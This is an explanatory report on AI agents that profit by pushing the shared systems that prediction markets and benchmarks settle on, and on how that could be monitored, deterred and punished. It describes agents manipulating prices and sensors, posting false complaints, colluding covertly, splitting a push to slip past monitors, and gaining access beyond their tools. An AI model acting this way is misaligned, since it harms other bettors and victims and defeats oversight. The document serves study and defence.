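| Contract | Settlement source | What feeds the source | Records to check |
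|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute Bitcoin price | Chainlink's average price | Prices on many exchanges | Orders on Binance and other large exchanges |
| Highest temperature in Paris | One airport weather station | The sensor and the air around it | Visits to the station, readings from its neighbours |
| Capture of Myrnohrad | A research group's war map | People who can edit the map | Edit history and logins |
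| Bank app outage (invented) | An outage tracker | Users' complaints | Complaints and the accounts that posted them |

No one appears to maintain such a map across markets. It would need constant updating, because sources and rules change, as they did for Polymarket's Paris and Bitcoin contracts. A language model could probably draft much of the map from the contracts' published terms, but someone would have to check it. The operators of the sources would also need to know that bets depend on their data. Météo-France might have guarded its thermometer more closely if Polymarket had told it how much money was bet on the reading.

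The map would work best for narrow sources, such as a contract's single thermometer, because the list of systems that can affect them is short. Almost anything can affect a large company's share price, so a list of the systems behind a share option would be too long to use. Fortunately, narrow sources are also where a small stake is most likely to give an agent reason to move a shared system.

### A body entitled to join the records

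India's securities regulator could demand Jane Street's trading records and treat four of the firm's companies as one trader. Nobody has an equivalent routine power over both a prediction market and a social network. The two platforms also can't make each other hand over the network's logs or the bettors' identities.

Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem in emergencies that spread across platforms, where the operators have no forum for coordinating a response and no legal protection for acting together. In the EU, companies can generally meet their duties under the AI Act to update regulators by filing periodic reports. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that regulators may learn too little from these reports about how agents behave after deployment, and recommends continuous monitoring, which would require more staff and better technical systems.

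Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act is a narrow precedent from US banking law. It protects financial institutions from liability when they share information with one another about suspected money laundering, but it doesn't cover a social network that shares information with a betting exchange.

A body that combined agents' records would need the power to obtain them from both sides, preferably before the exchange pays out. It would also need a way to get the principal's name if the evidence justified it.

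### What a push looks like in joined records

Suppose all five pieces existed in the outage example. The exchange's records would show that principal 7 holds the 2,000 outage contracts, and the social network's would show that accounts belonging to principal 7 posted 150 complaints between 11:50 and noon. The map would connect the two sets of records. Investigators would still have to rule out coincidence.

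Investigators could start with Zhang's test of whether the action makes sense without the stake. With an agent, they can also look at its assigned task, which is often in writing. If none of the marketing firm's clients asked for complaints about a bank, the posts served no purpose except to win the bet. This test is far from perfect, because agents also do pointless things by mistake, and a language model can usually give a plausible reason for what it did.

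Timing is another clue. The complaints arrived in the last ten minutes before settlement, and the suspicious Bitcoin orders in the last ten seconds. Investigators should compare the agent's behaviour near settlement with its behaviour at other times, since some agents are always busy at that time of day.

The effects of a push also tend to fade. The temperature in Paris dropped back after the spike, and the false advance disappeared from the Ukraine war map. Once the contract has paid, nobody has a reason to keep up the complaints. But investigators can see the effects fade only after settlement, so the exchange would have to delay the payout to use this evidence before the money left. The test also fails when the damage is permanent, as with a fire.

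Joined records would help most with telling hedging apart from manipulation. A dealer who has sold "Up" contracts and buys Bitcoin to cover them pushes the price against his own contract position. A manipulator who holds "Up" contracts also buys Bitcoin, but this pushes the price in their favour. The two orders look the same on Binance, so an observer needs to see the contracts as well to distinguish them.

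### The problem of false alarms

Real pushes are probably rare, so even an accurate test would mostly flag innocent agents. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 pairs of one agent and one stake, and 50 of them involve a real push. The monitor first looks for actions that make no sense without the stake. This test catches 90% of real pushes and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. It produces 45 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones.

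If each alert took an investigator a day, clearing them all would take about 46 people a full year. The monitor therefore gives the flagged pairs a timing test that catches 80% of real pushes and wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs. Finally, it checks whether the effect faded, a test that catches 90% of real pushes and wrongly flags 2% of the other pairs.

| Tests applied | Real pushes flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
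|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 45 | About 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Purpose and timing | 36 | 500 | 7% |
| Purpose, timing and fading | About 32 | 10 | 76% |

One investigator could clear the remaining 42 alerts in about two months. In exchange, the monitor now misses 18 of the 50 real pushes.

This calculation assumes that the signals are independent, so an innocent action that fails the purpose test is no more likely than any other innocent action to fail the timing test. In practice, the same innocent behaviour can fail several tests. For example, many ordinary trading programs place orders at round times, when contracts also tend to settle, and the price effect of a large order often fades no matter who placed it.

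Suppose such programs account for 1,000 of the first 10,000 false alarms, and each of the two later tests wrongly flags half of those that remain. Then 250 of these programs remain after all three tests, along with nine other innocent agents. Investigators now have 259 false alarms and 32 real pushes, so only about one alert in nine is real.

Using the map before running any of these tests can reduce false alarms. If only 20,000 of the million agents had touched a system that feeds their stake's settlement source, the purpose test alone would produce about 200 false alarms instead of 10,000. But if the map leaves out a way to influence the source, the monitor will miss every push that uses it.

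These rates are invented, and the real ones could be worse. The Polymarket study suggests a false-alarm rate of about 6% for a test based only on the size of a late burst.

### Who could run it?

| Operator | Stakes it can see | Actions it can see | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Those that appear in the agent's instructions, tools or memory | What its own models do through its service | Other developers' agents, the principal's other holdings |
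| Exchange or broker | Its customers' positions | Trades on its own market | Actions on the target system |
| Social network or other target platform | Usually none | Its users' actions | Who gains |
| Shared industry body | Whatever members provide | Whatever members provide | Companies that don't join |
| Regulator | Whatever it can legally demand | Whatever it can legally demand | Foreign services, anonymous accounts |

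AI developers are best placed to see what an agent was trying to do. A developer might see an agent read the tracker's count, check the value of its contracts and write the complaints, all in one session. Nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these three companies could monitor a large share of the prominent agents.

Developers wouldn't see everything their agents do. The AI Agent Index gives the example of HubSpot, which lets businesses build agents on its platform. Those businesses can't inspect the underlying model, and HubSpot can't anticipate every way they will use their agents. A developer that reported suspicious agents would also be reporting its own paying customers.

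An exchange has a stronger reason to investigate, because manipulation drives away honest bettors. It already knows who won and when each contract settles, and it can delay a payout. But it can't see the manipulation itself without help from the target platform.

An industry body could combine the two halves, as IC360 already does for suspicious betting across several sports operators. Such a body could start sooner than a new regulator, but membership would be voluntary, and an offshore exchange that profits from heavy trading might choose not to join.

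Regulators can compel companies to take part, at least within their own countries. But a financial regulator has little experience with social media logs, and an AI regulator may know little about trading. Governments' AI safety institutes are another candidate, since they have technical expertise and existing relationships with AI companies. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes that they monitor public data for signs that people have lost control of an AI system, including unusual financial activity. That data might show a strange burst of complaints about a bank, but probably not who had bet on it.

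Dividing the work is probably the most practical arrangement. Exchanges would start inquiries, since they know which contracts were close and who won. A body with legal authority would match the exchange's records with the target platform's. AI developers would then answer specific questions about what a suspected agent was doing, without handing over every customer's conversations. Prediction markets are a good place to start because their contracts name their settlement sources.

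### Objections

A system that can match people's bets with their posts could reveal their finances and politics to anyone who misused it. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity can hinder whistleblowing and put people in danger. The matching body could limit the risk by searching only accounts that the map connects to a contract, searching them only around settlement, and using scrambled codes instead of names. The scrambling would need a secret key, because without one a computer could quickly try all billion possible nine-digit US taxpayer numbers and work out whose code was whose.

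Kurshan and colleagues mention two further privacy techniques. *Secure multiparty computation* suits this search because it would let an exchange and a social network find the customers they share without showing each other their full lists. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal almost nothing about any individual. It would work for a report on how much agents trade, but not for finding a particular manipulator. Neither technique protects people from a government that abuses its legal right to the names.

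Cost is a serious objection too. CAT's budget of over $248 million covers only records in a standard format, and posts, map edits and sensor readings are much more varied. Nobody appears to have estimated what a system for agents would cost, but leaving records where they are and requesting them when needed would be far cheaper than copying everything into one database. If trading on Kalshi and Polymarket continued at its April 2026 pace of about $24 billion a month, a fee of one basis point would raise about $29 million a year, roughly 12% of CAT's budget.

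Some people will run agents on their own hardware, using models that anyone can download. No AI developer has logs of those agents, and nobody can force them to carry an honest ID. But the agent still needs an account to place a bet and usually another to influence the target. If the matching uses the account holder's identity, it works whether the target was influenced by a registered agent, an unregistered one or a person, so private hardware is a smaller obstacle than anonymous accounts. Chan, Kolt and colleagues also suggest that financial services could limit how fast an AI system without an ID can act, without blocking it completely.

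An agent is harder to catch when an accomplice holds the stake. Suppose 1,000 people hold the outage contract and 1,000 posted complaints about the bank. If the monitor looks for people who did both, it can find at most 1,000 matches. If it looks for any bettor who might be working with any poster, it has to consider a million pairs, which brings back the problem of false alarms. Investigators could look for payments between a bettor and a poster, or for one person's posts repeatedly coming just before the other's wins. Agents may also leave better evidence than human conspirators. The shop owner's investment agent, for example, asked her social media agent in writing for a post about food poisoning. But an accomplice who helped once and took cash would probably go undetected.

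A principal could also divide the push among many agents, so that each does very little. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of three customer service departments whose agents keep passing the same customers around in a circle. General support sends 13% of its cases to technical specialists instead of the usual 12%, and the other departments' figures are just as close to normal. Each department's monitor detects nothing unusual, and only the three departments' combined data would reveal the circle. Similarly, 150 agents that each post one complaint would each look harmless if monitored separately.

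If the agents' IDs link them to the same principal, the monitor can add up their actions. Without that link, it may have to infer that they are working together, and Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, warn that this can be impossible. Agents can hide coordination so well that it looks like ordinary conversation, even to someone who can read every message. Investigators would then have to start with whoever collected the winnings and work backwards. They can do that on an exchange that checks its customers' identities, but on Polymarket's offshore market they may find only an anonymous wallet.

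## Can rules remove the incentive or assign the blame?

Monitors would have less to catch if pushing a shared system were profitable less often. When a contract settles on a market price, whoever writes the contract can change the settlement rule so that a brief push is nearly worthless. Such changes do less against a false measurement or report, which may cost almost nothing to produce. If a push happens anyway, blame is hard to assign under US law because it depends on what somebody intended, and a learning agent may have found the strategy without anyone intending it.

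### Why averaging works

In the earlier Bitcoin example, buying and reselling $3 million of Bitcoin cost $975 and raised the chance of winning by 0.40, so the break-even stake was about 2,440 one-dollar contracts. Suppose instead that the contract settles on the average price over the final 60 seconds, and that the price rise fades within ten seconds. One trade then lifts the price for only a sixth of that minute. To raise the average as much as before, the agent has to make the trade six times, which costs $5,850 and raises the break-even stake to about 14,600 contracts.

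The agent could instead make one push six times as large, but that would cost even more. Buying $18 million of Bitcoin would raise the price by 15 basis points and cost $13,500 in price impact and $3,600 in fees. The break-even stake would be about 42,750 contracts.

The factor of six depends on the price falling back after each purchase. If a purchase at the start of the minute kept the price up until the end, one purchase would be enough and averaging would not add to the cost. Buying early would still be riskier than buying late, because other traders would have most of a minute to sell at the higher price.

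Averaging also doesn't raise the cost in every round. If the average is on course, with ten seconds left, to finish a fifth of a basis point below the strike, a single $975 push would still carry it over, but such rounds are rare. Suppose price changes follow a bell curve and half of them, as on Polymarket, are under 6.6 basis points. One push could then decide a single reading in the roughly 10% of rounds that would finish less than 2.5 basis points below the strike. It could decide a 60-second average only in the 1.7% that would finish less than 0.4 basis points below. The agent would have about five chances a day with averaging, instead of 29. This is consistent with Polymarket's experience, where most signs of pushing disappeared after the switch to a 60-second average.

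Dai and colleagues mention other ways to weaken the incentive. An exchange could settle the contract at a randomly chosen moment in the last minute. A ten-second push would then cover that moment one time in six, so the break-even stake would again be about 14,600 contracts. Another option is a tax on late Bitcoin purchases. At 0.05%, it would add $1,500 to the cost of the push and raise the break-even stake to about 6,200 contracts. But Polymarket can't tax trades on Binance, and a government tax would apply to everyone who bought Bitcoin at that moment.

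### Which trades should count

A benchmark's designer also has to decide how much each trade counts. Duffie and Dworczak (2021), in *Robust benchmark design*, treat a benchmark as an estimate of an asset's fair value, made from the trades of people whose profits depend on the estimate. Small trades should count for almost nothing, because making one at a price far from fair value costs little. Suppose a manipulator pays $110 for one share while someone else buys 99 shares at $100 each in a single trade. The simple average of the two prices is $105, but the average weighted by trade size is $100.10.

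Weighting trades by size also prevents a manipulator from gaining influence by splitting one order into ten, which would work if every trade counted equally. In an earlier version of their paper, Duffie and Dworczak found that the volume-weighted average is the best of the simple unbiased formulas when nobody can detect or deter such splitting.

This kind of average can still be manipulated, as the Michigan agents learned to do. But the most accurate benchmark allows some manipulation, according to the World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014), which summarises the same research, because a formula that removes every incentive to manipulate has to make poor use of honest trades. Zhang gives the example of a new formula for the VIX volatility index that would cut the noise from manipulation by a factor of 140 but keep only 68.8% of the index's sensitivity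 to real changes in volatility.

Other researchers disagree about volume weighting. Jarrow and Li (2022) model a large trader who hides her trades among ordinary ones, and find that volume weighting encourages her to manipulate while equal weighting discourages it. Zhang recommends that a benchmark covering several markets give more weight to the liquid and competitive ones, which aren't always those with the most trading. The best formula therefore depends on whether a manipulator is more likely to make many small trades or to dominate a busy market.

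### When the reading is false

Averaging deters price manipulation because holding a price up costs money, but heating a thermometer for five hours costs little more than heating it for 12 minutes. Keeping it 5°C above the true temperature for five hours would add about 1°C to a 24-hour average. Averaging still helps a little, because someone is more likely to find a heater that stays in place longer. It doesn't help at all if the manipulator can edit the stored data, because a program can change a day's worth of readings as easily as one.

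Taking the median of several instruments is a better defence. Suppose five weather stations read 18.1, 18.3, 18.4, 18.6 and 18.8°C, and someone heats the middle one to 23°C. The mean rises by 0.9°C, but the median rises only from 18.4 to 18.6. To move the median further, the manipulator has to reach more stations. (If all five send their data through one computer, an intruder needs only that computer.)

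Waiting to settle also helps when someone is likely to correct the error. The false advance on the Ukraine war map disappeared within hours, so a contract that settled a day later would have paid out on the corrected map. But an exchange that waits should stop taking bets until it settles, or the reward for interfering will keep growing, as it did during the dispute over the missile near Beit Shemesh.

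### Which contracts, and how many

Under US law, an exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The exchange can itself certify that a contract meets this standard, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* explains.

In March 2026 the CFTC asked exchanges to talk to it before opening markets that might be vulnerable to manipulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). The guidance suggested avoiding contracts whose outcome one person can easily manipulate, such as bets on a single player's statistics (Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC Issues New Guidance for Prediction Markets* (2026)). It created no new obligations.

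A rule the CFTC proposed in June went further. It would bar bets on a single baseball pitch or a player's injury but generally allow bets on final scores, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration unveils new prediction market regulations*. The CFTC would also consider whether a contract carries a particular risk of manipulation or has a weak settlement process. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reported that the CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December 2026. Its terms may differ from the June proposal.

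Asking whether one person controls the outcome works well for a bet on a pitch but badly for a five-minute Bitcoin contract. Nobody controls the price of Bitcoin, but one large order can decide whether it is above or below the contract's threshold at settlement. Dai and colleagues argue that such contracts raise exactly the concern behind the US standard. Regulators could instead compare the cost of moving the settlement figure across the threshold with the most one trader could win by doing so. An exchange could estimate both before listing a contract, at least when the figure is a market price.

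A *position limit* caps how much one trader can win. US rules limit speculators' positions in 25 physical commodity futures, including wheat and natural gas, and exempt genuine hedges. In the Bitcoin example, a cap of 2,000 contracts per person would make the push unprofitable, because it would cost $975 and gain at most $800. With a 60-second average, the exchange could raise the cap to about 14,000 contracts and inconvenience far fewer honest bettors.

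Caps fail if one person can open many accounts. In the Polymarket rounds with the largest upward bursts, the suspected manipulators held about 8,800 contracts between them, which would fit into five accounts under a cap of 2,000. Exchanges would have to add up each principal's positions across accounts and rival exchanges, or traders could move to another market, as Amaranth did. If a push costs nothing, as with the false complaints about the bank, even ten contracts can make it worthwhile, and a cap low enough to prevent that would make the market unusable.

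### Keeping agents away from stakes

Rules could also bar an agent from holding stakes in systems it can affect. Exchanges have begun to do something similar with people. Kalshi now requires traders in sensitive markets to verify where they work, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*. For an agent, the exchange would ask which tools and accounts it can use. The rule would then stop the marketing agent with 300 social media accounts from betting on an outage tracker that counts complaints.

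The ban is hard to apply to an agent with wide reach. An agent that can send email might influence almost any company, so a strict ban would stop it from owning shares at all. A list of an agent's tools may also be incomplete, as it was for the Claude model that got a PyPI account during a security test. The ban is most practical for contracts with a narrow settlement source, such as one thermometer or one map.

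A strict ban would also prevent some honest hedging. Suppose an agent runs a factory that will use 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity next month, and buys futures on the same amount. Like the airline with its fuel futures, the factory gains nothing from a higher price, but the ban would forbid the futures because the factory's demand can affect the price.

A better rule would cap the agent's futures at the amount of electricity it needs. If the agent held futures on 3,000 megawatt-hours, more than it needs, a $10 rise in the price would earn the owner a net $20,000, giving the agent a reason to push the price up.

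This looser rule doesn't suit all-or-nothing contracts. A ski resort might buy protection that pays $100,000 if less than 50 centimetres of snow falls in a month. If 51 centimetres fell, an agent that manages the resort's snow gauge could earn its owner $100,000 by under-reporting the total by two centimetres. Because ticket sales fall gradually as snow gets scarcer, a contract that paid a little more for each missing centimetre would still protect the resort and give the agent much less reason to misreport.

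### Hiding the principal's positions

A developer can also leave the principal's positions out of the agent's reward. That would have helped the bank whose agent started overpaying for shares once its score included the bank's other contracts. But it can backfire when the positions are a hedge. If the factory's agent is scored only on the electricity bill, a $10 fall in the price improves its score by $10,000, so the agent has a reason to push the price down. Adding the futures to the score would cancel that incentive.

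An agent that also follows written instructions may still act on any position it can see. The company could hide its brokerage statements, but the agent might work out what they contain from the company's bank balance, because exchanges settle gains and losses on futures every day. If the balance rises by an unexplained $5,000 when gas goes up five cents, and falls by $3,000 when gas goes down three cents, the company probably has futures on 100,000 units of gas.

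Hiding positions from an agent therefore means hiding the bank account too, which is easier if the agent schedules machines than if it pays bills. An agent that can't see the positions also can't warn its owner about a conflict of interest.

A company that needs both hedging and scheduling could give the jobs to separate agents. The scheduling agent would send the hedging agent a single number, its forecast of electricity use, and receive nothing back. The company could then hedge without giving the hedging agent a way to ask for a shutdown. This separation would fail if both agents could also read the same inbox.

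### Emergency stops

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised the question for the Bank of England's simulation work to explore and did not propose a rule.

Such a stop could limit the damage from a crash, including a deliberate one, but it would do nothing about small pushes. US stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. The push in the Bitcoin example moved the price by 2.5 basis points, 280 times less.

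Halts can also make a fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early twice in the first four days, and the regulator suspended the rule. One common explanation is that investors rushed to sell while they still could. A halt rule also creates a new threshold that someone could profit from pushing prices past. An agent that had bet on trading stopping would have a reason to sell if the market were already down 6.9%.

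Pausing one contract's payout makes more sense for small pushes. In Paris, an exchange that automatically compared the airport's readings with those of neighbouring stations could have held the money until Météo-France had inspected the sensor. Trade in everything else could have continued, though honest winners would have waited longer for their money.

### Why US law asks about intent

US manipulation law generally requires *scienter*, meaning that the wrongdoer acted knowingly or with intent. In a traditional commodities case, the government must prove that the accused could influence the price, that the price was artificial, and that the accused both caused and intended the artificial price. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 changed what authorities must prove about intent, partly by adding a fraud provision to commodities law, as *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* notes.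 Under the CFTC's rule based on that provision, recklessness can be enough. Someone is reckless if they ignore a serious risk that they know about or that is too obvious to miss.

Intent matters because, as Fischel and Ross argued, a manipulative purchase can look just like an honest one. US appeals courts disagree about whether trading alone can be illegal manipulation of a stock, according to Fox and colleagues.

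This law works well enough for ordinary trading software, because a person decides what the software should do. In 2015 a jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing with two programs. His programmer testified that Coscia had wanted them to act "like a decoy", so prosecutors could use his instructions to show intent.

The agents in the Michigan experiments received no such instruction. If a firm ran one of them in a real market, its staff could truthfully say they had asked only for profit. In *Agentic AI and securities law*, the lawyer Joe Hall writes that the law of manipulation was "built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market", and that agentic AI directly threatens this approach.

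The firm's excuse would get weaker once a compliance officer had seen the agent overpay for shares at the close and gain on a contract, because leaving it running would then start to look reckless. But this also gives the firm a reason not to monitor the agent's trades.

A language model might leave better evidence, such as a written plan to raise the price before settlement. A court would still have to decide whose intention the plan expresses. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) distinguishes attributing intentions to an AI system from giving it legal status. A court could accept that an agent's behaviour was purposeful without treating the agent as a person who can be sued. The court would then need a rule for when the agent's purpose counts as its principal's.

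Blame could also fall on the developer. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, describes an article in which the law professor Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent after a customer has started using it. Lee argues that existing agency law has no category for them.

### The European approach

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation mainly by its effects. A trade can break the law if it is likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or to hold a price at an artificial level. The trader can defend the trade on the grounds that it had a legitimate reason and followed accepted market practice. Supplying false information to a benchmark breaks the law if the person knew or ought to have known it was false.

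A European regulator could therefore act against a firm whose agent learned to manipulate a benchmark, without having to prove that anyone planned it. Intent still matters for the harshest punishments, because a companion directive requires EU countries to criminalize serious manipulation only when it is intentional. The regulation protects financial markets and benchmarks, so it may not cover a bet on a thermometer reading if national law treats the bet as gambling.

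### Relying less on intent

Barr and colleagues have proposed moving US law in a similar direction. They would define manipulation by conduct, give brokers duties to prevent it, and introduce lighter penalties that are easier to impose.

A conduct-based definition must allow honest trades near settlement. Suppose a trader owns 10,000 shares and has sold futures on the same number, which is a common arbitrage. When the futures expire, she sells the shares at the close. If her selling lowers the price by ten cents, she loses $1,000 on the shares and gains $1,000 on the futures. A ban on any late trade that benefits the trader's contracts would prohibit her sale, even though she gains nothing from the lower price.

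The definition should therefore compare the size of the contracts with the size of the trade. If she had sold futures on 73,000 shares, which would match the ratio SEBI alleged in the Jane Street case, the same ten cents would earn her $7,300 for a loss of $1,000. A rule could presume manipulation when someone trades heavily just before settlement and holds contracts worth several times the trade, unless the trader can give another reason.

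Brokers could stop some of these trades before they happen. US brokers must already have controls that block orders above preset credit limits and orders that look like errors. A broker with separate accounts for agents, such as Robinhood, could also block large purchases of a stock late in the day if the agent or its owner holds options on that stock that expire that day. But the broker wouldn't know about a bet on Polymarket, and someone who trades directly on a cryptocurrency exchange may not have a broker.

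If regulators had less to prove, they could punish more of the pushes they detect, but fines would still have to be large unless monitoring also improved. With a one-in-300 chance of punishment, deterring the Bitcoin push took a penalty of about $2.1 million. Suppose the chance is that low because regulators detect one push in 100 and can prove intent in a third of those cases. If they no longer had to prove intent and won every case, the penalty would still have to be about $700,000.

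Donald, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, suggests a middle way. Intent would remain part of the offence, but the law would presume it from behaviour that very probably shows manipulation. The accused could then try to prove otherwise. An AI agent's owner might do this with records of what the agent was trained on and told to do, so firms would have a reason to keep them.

### The case for keeping intent

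Honest traders sometimes make the same trades a manipulator would. The CFTC accused the trading firm DRW of manipulating the price of an interest rate future in 2011 by bidding during the period that set its daily settlement price. DRW owned the futures, so it gained when the price rose. In 2018 a federal judge ruled for the firm, finding that it had made genuine bids at prices it thought were fair, and that the CFTC had not shown that the resulting price was artificial. A rule based only on the timing and direction of the bids and the firm's stake in the price would probably have treated them as manipulation.

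Such a rule could also make manipulation easier by scaring honest traders away from the last minute before settlement. Fewer orders would then set the price, so each one would move it further.

The argument is strongest in criminal law. Scienter, meaning intent or knowledge of wrongdoing, provides "the dividing line between innocent and wrongful conduct" in most criminal cases, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (2025). It would be unjust to imprison the owner of a small shop because an agent she asked to manage her savings learned to move a share price.

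Making someone give back the profit her agent earned by moving a shared system is much less unfair than convicting her of a crime she didn't intend. The best compromise is probably to require intent for criminal charges but let regulators recover the profit without it, with an exception for hedges and arbitrage of matching size. Larger civil fines could depend on whether the firm tested its agent and responded to warnings, so that a firm that avoided looking for problems would pay more than one that looked and fixed them.

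### Making developers pay

Recovering the profit doesn't compensate the people harmed. A draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). As of early December 2026, it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

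Liability for unintended actions would remove the need to prove intent. It would also give developers a reason to train their models to refuse to push shared systems, which would protect against agents whose owners never think about the problem. But a developer usually can't see its customers' bets. Unless the law let it recover money from the customer, it might pay for harm that only the customer could have foreseen, while the customer kept the winnings.

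Victims would struggle to use such a law when each of them loses very little. In the earlier example, the Bitcoin push shifted $125,000 between the holders of $500 million of other contracts. Someone with $10,000 of those contracts would have lost $2.50, too little to justify a lawsuit or perhaps to notice. The shops that stopped taking the bank's app over lunch would have larger losses, but they would first have to discover that an AI agent had written the complaints.
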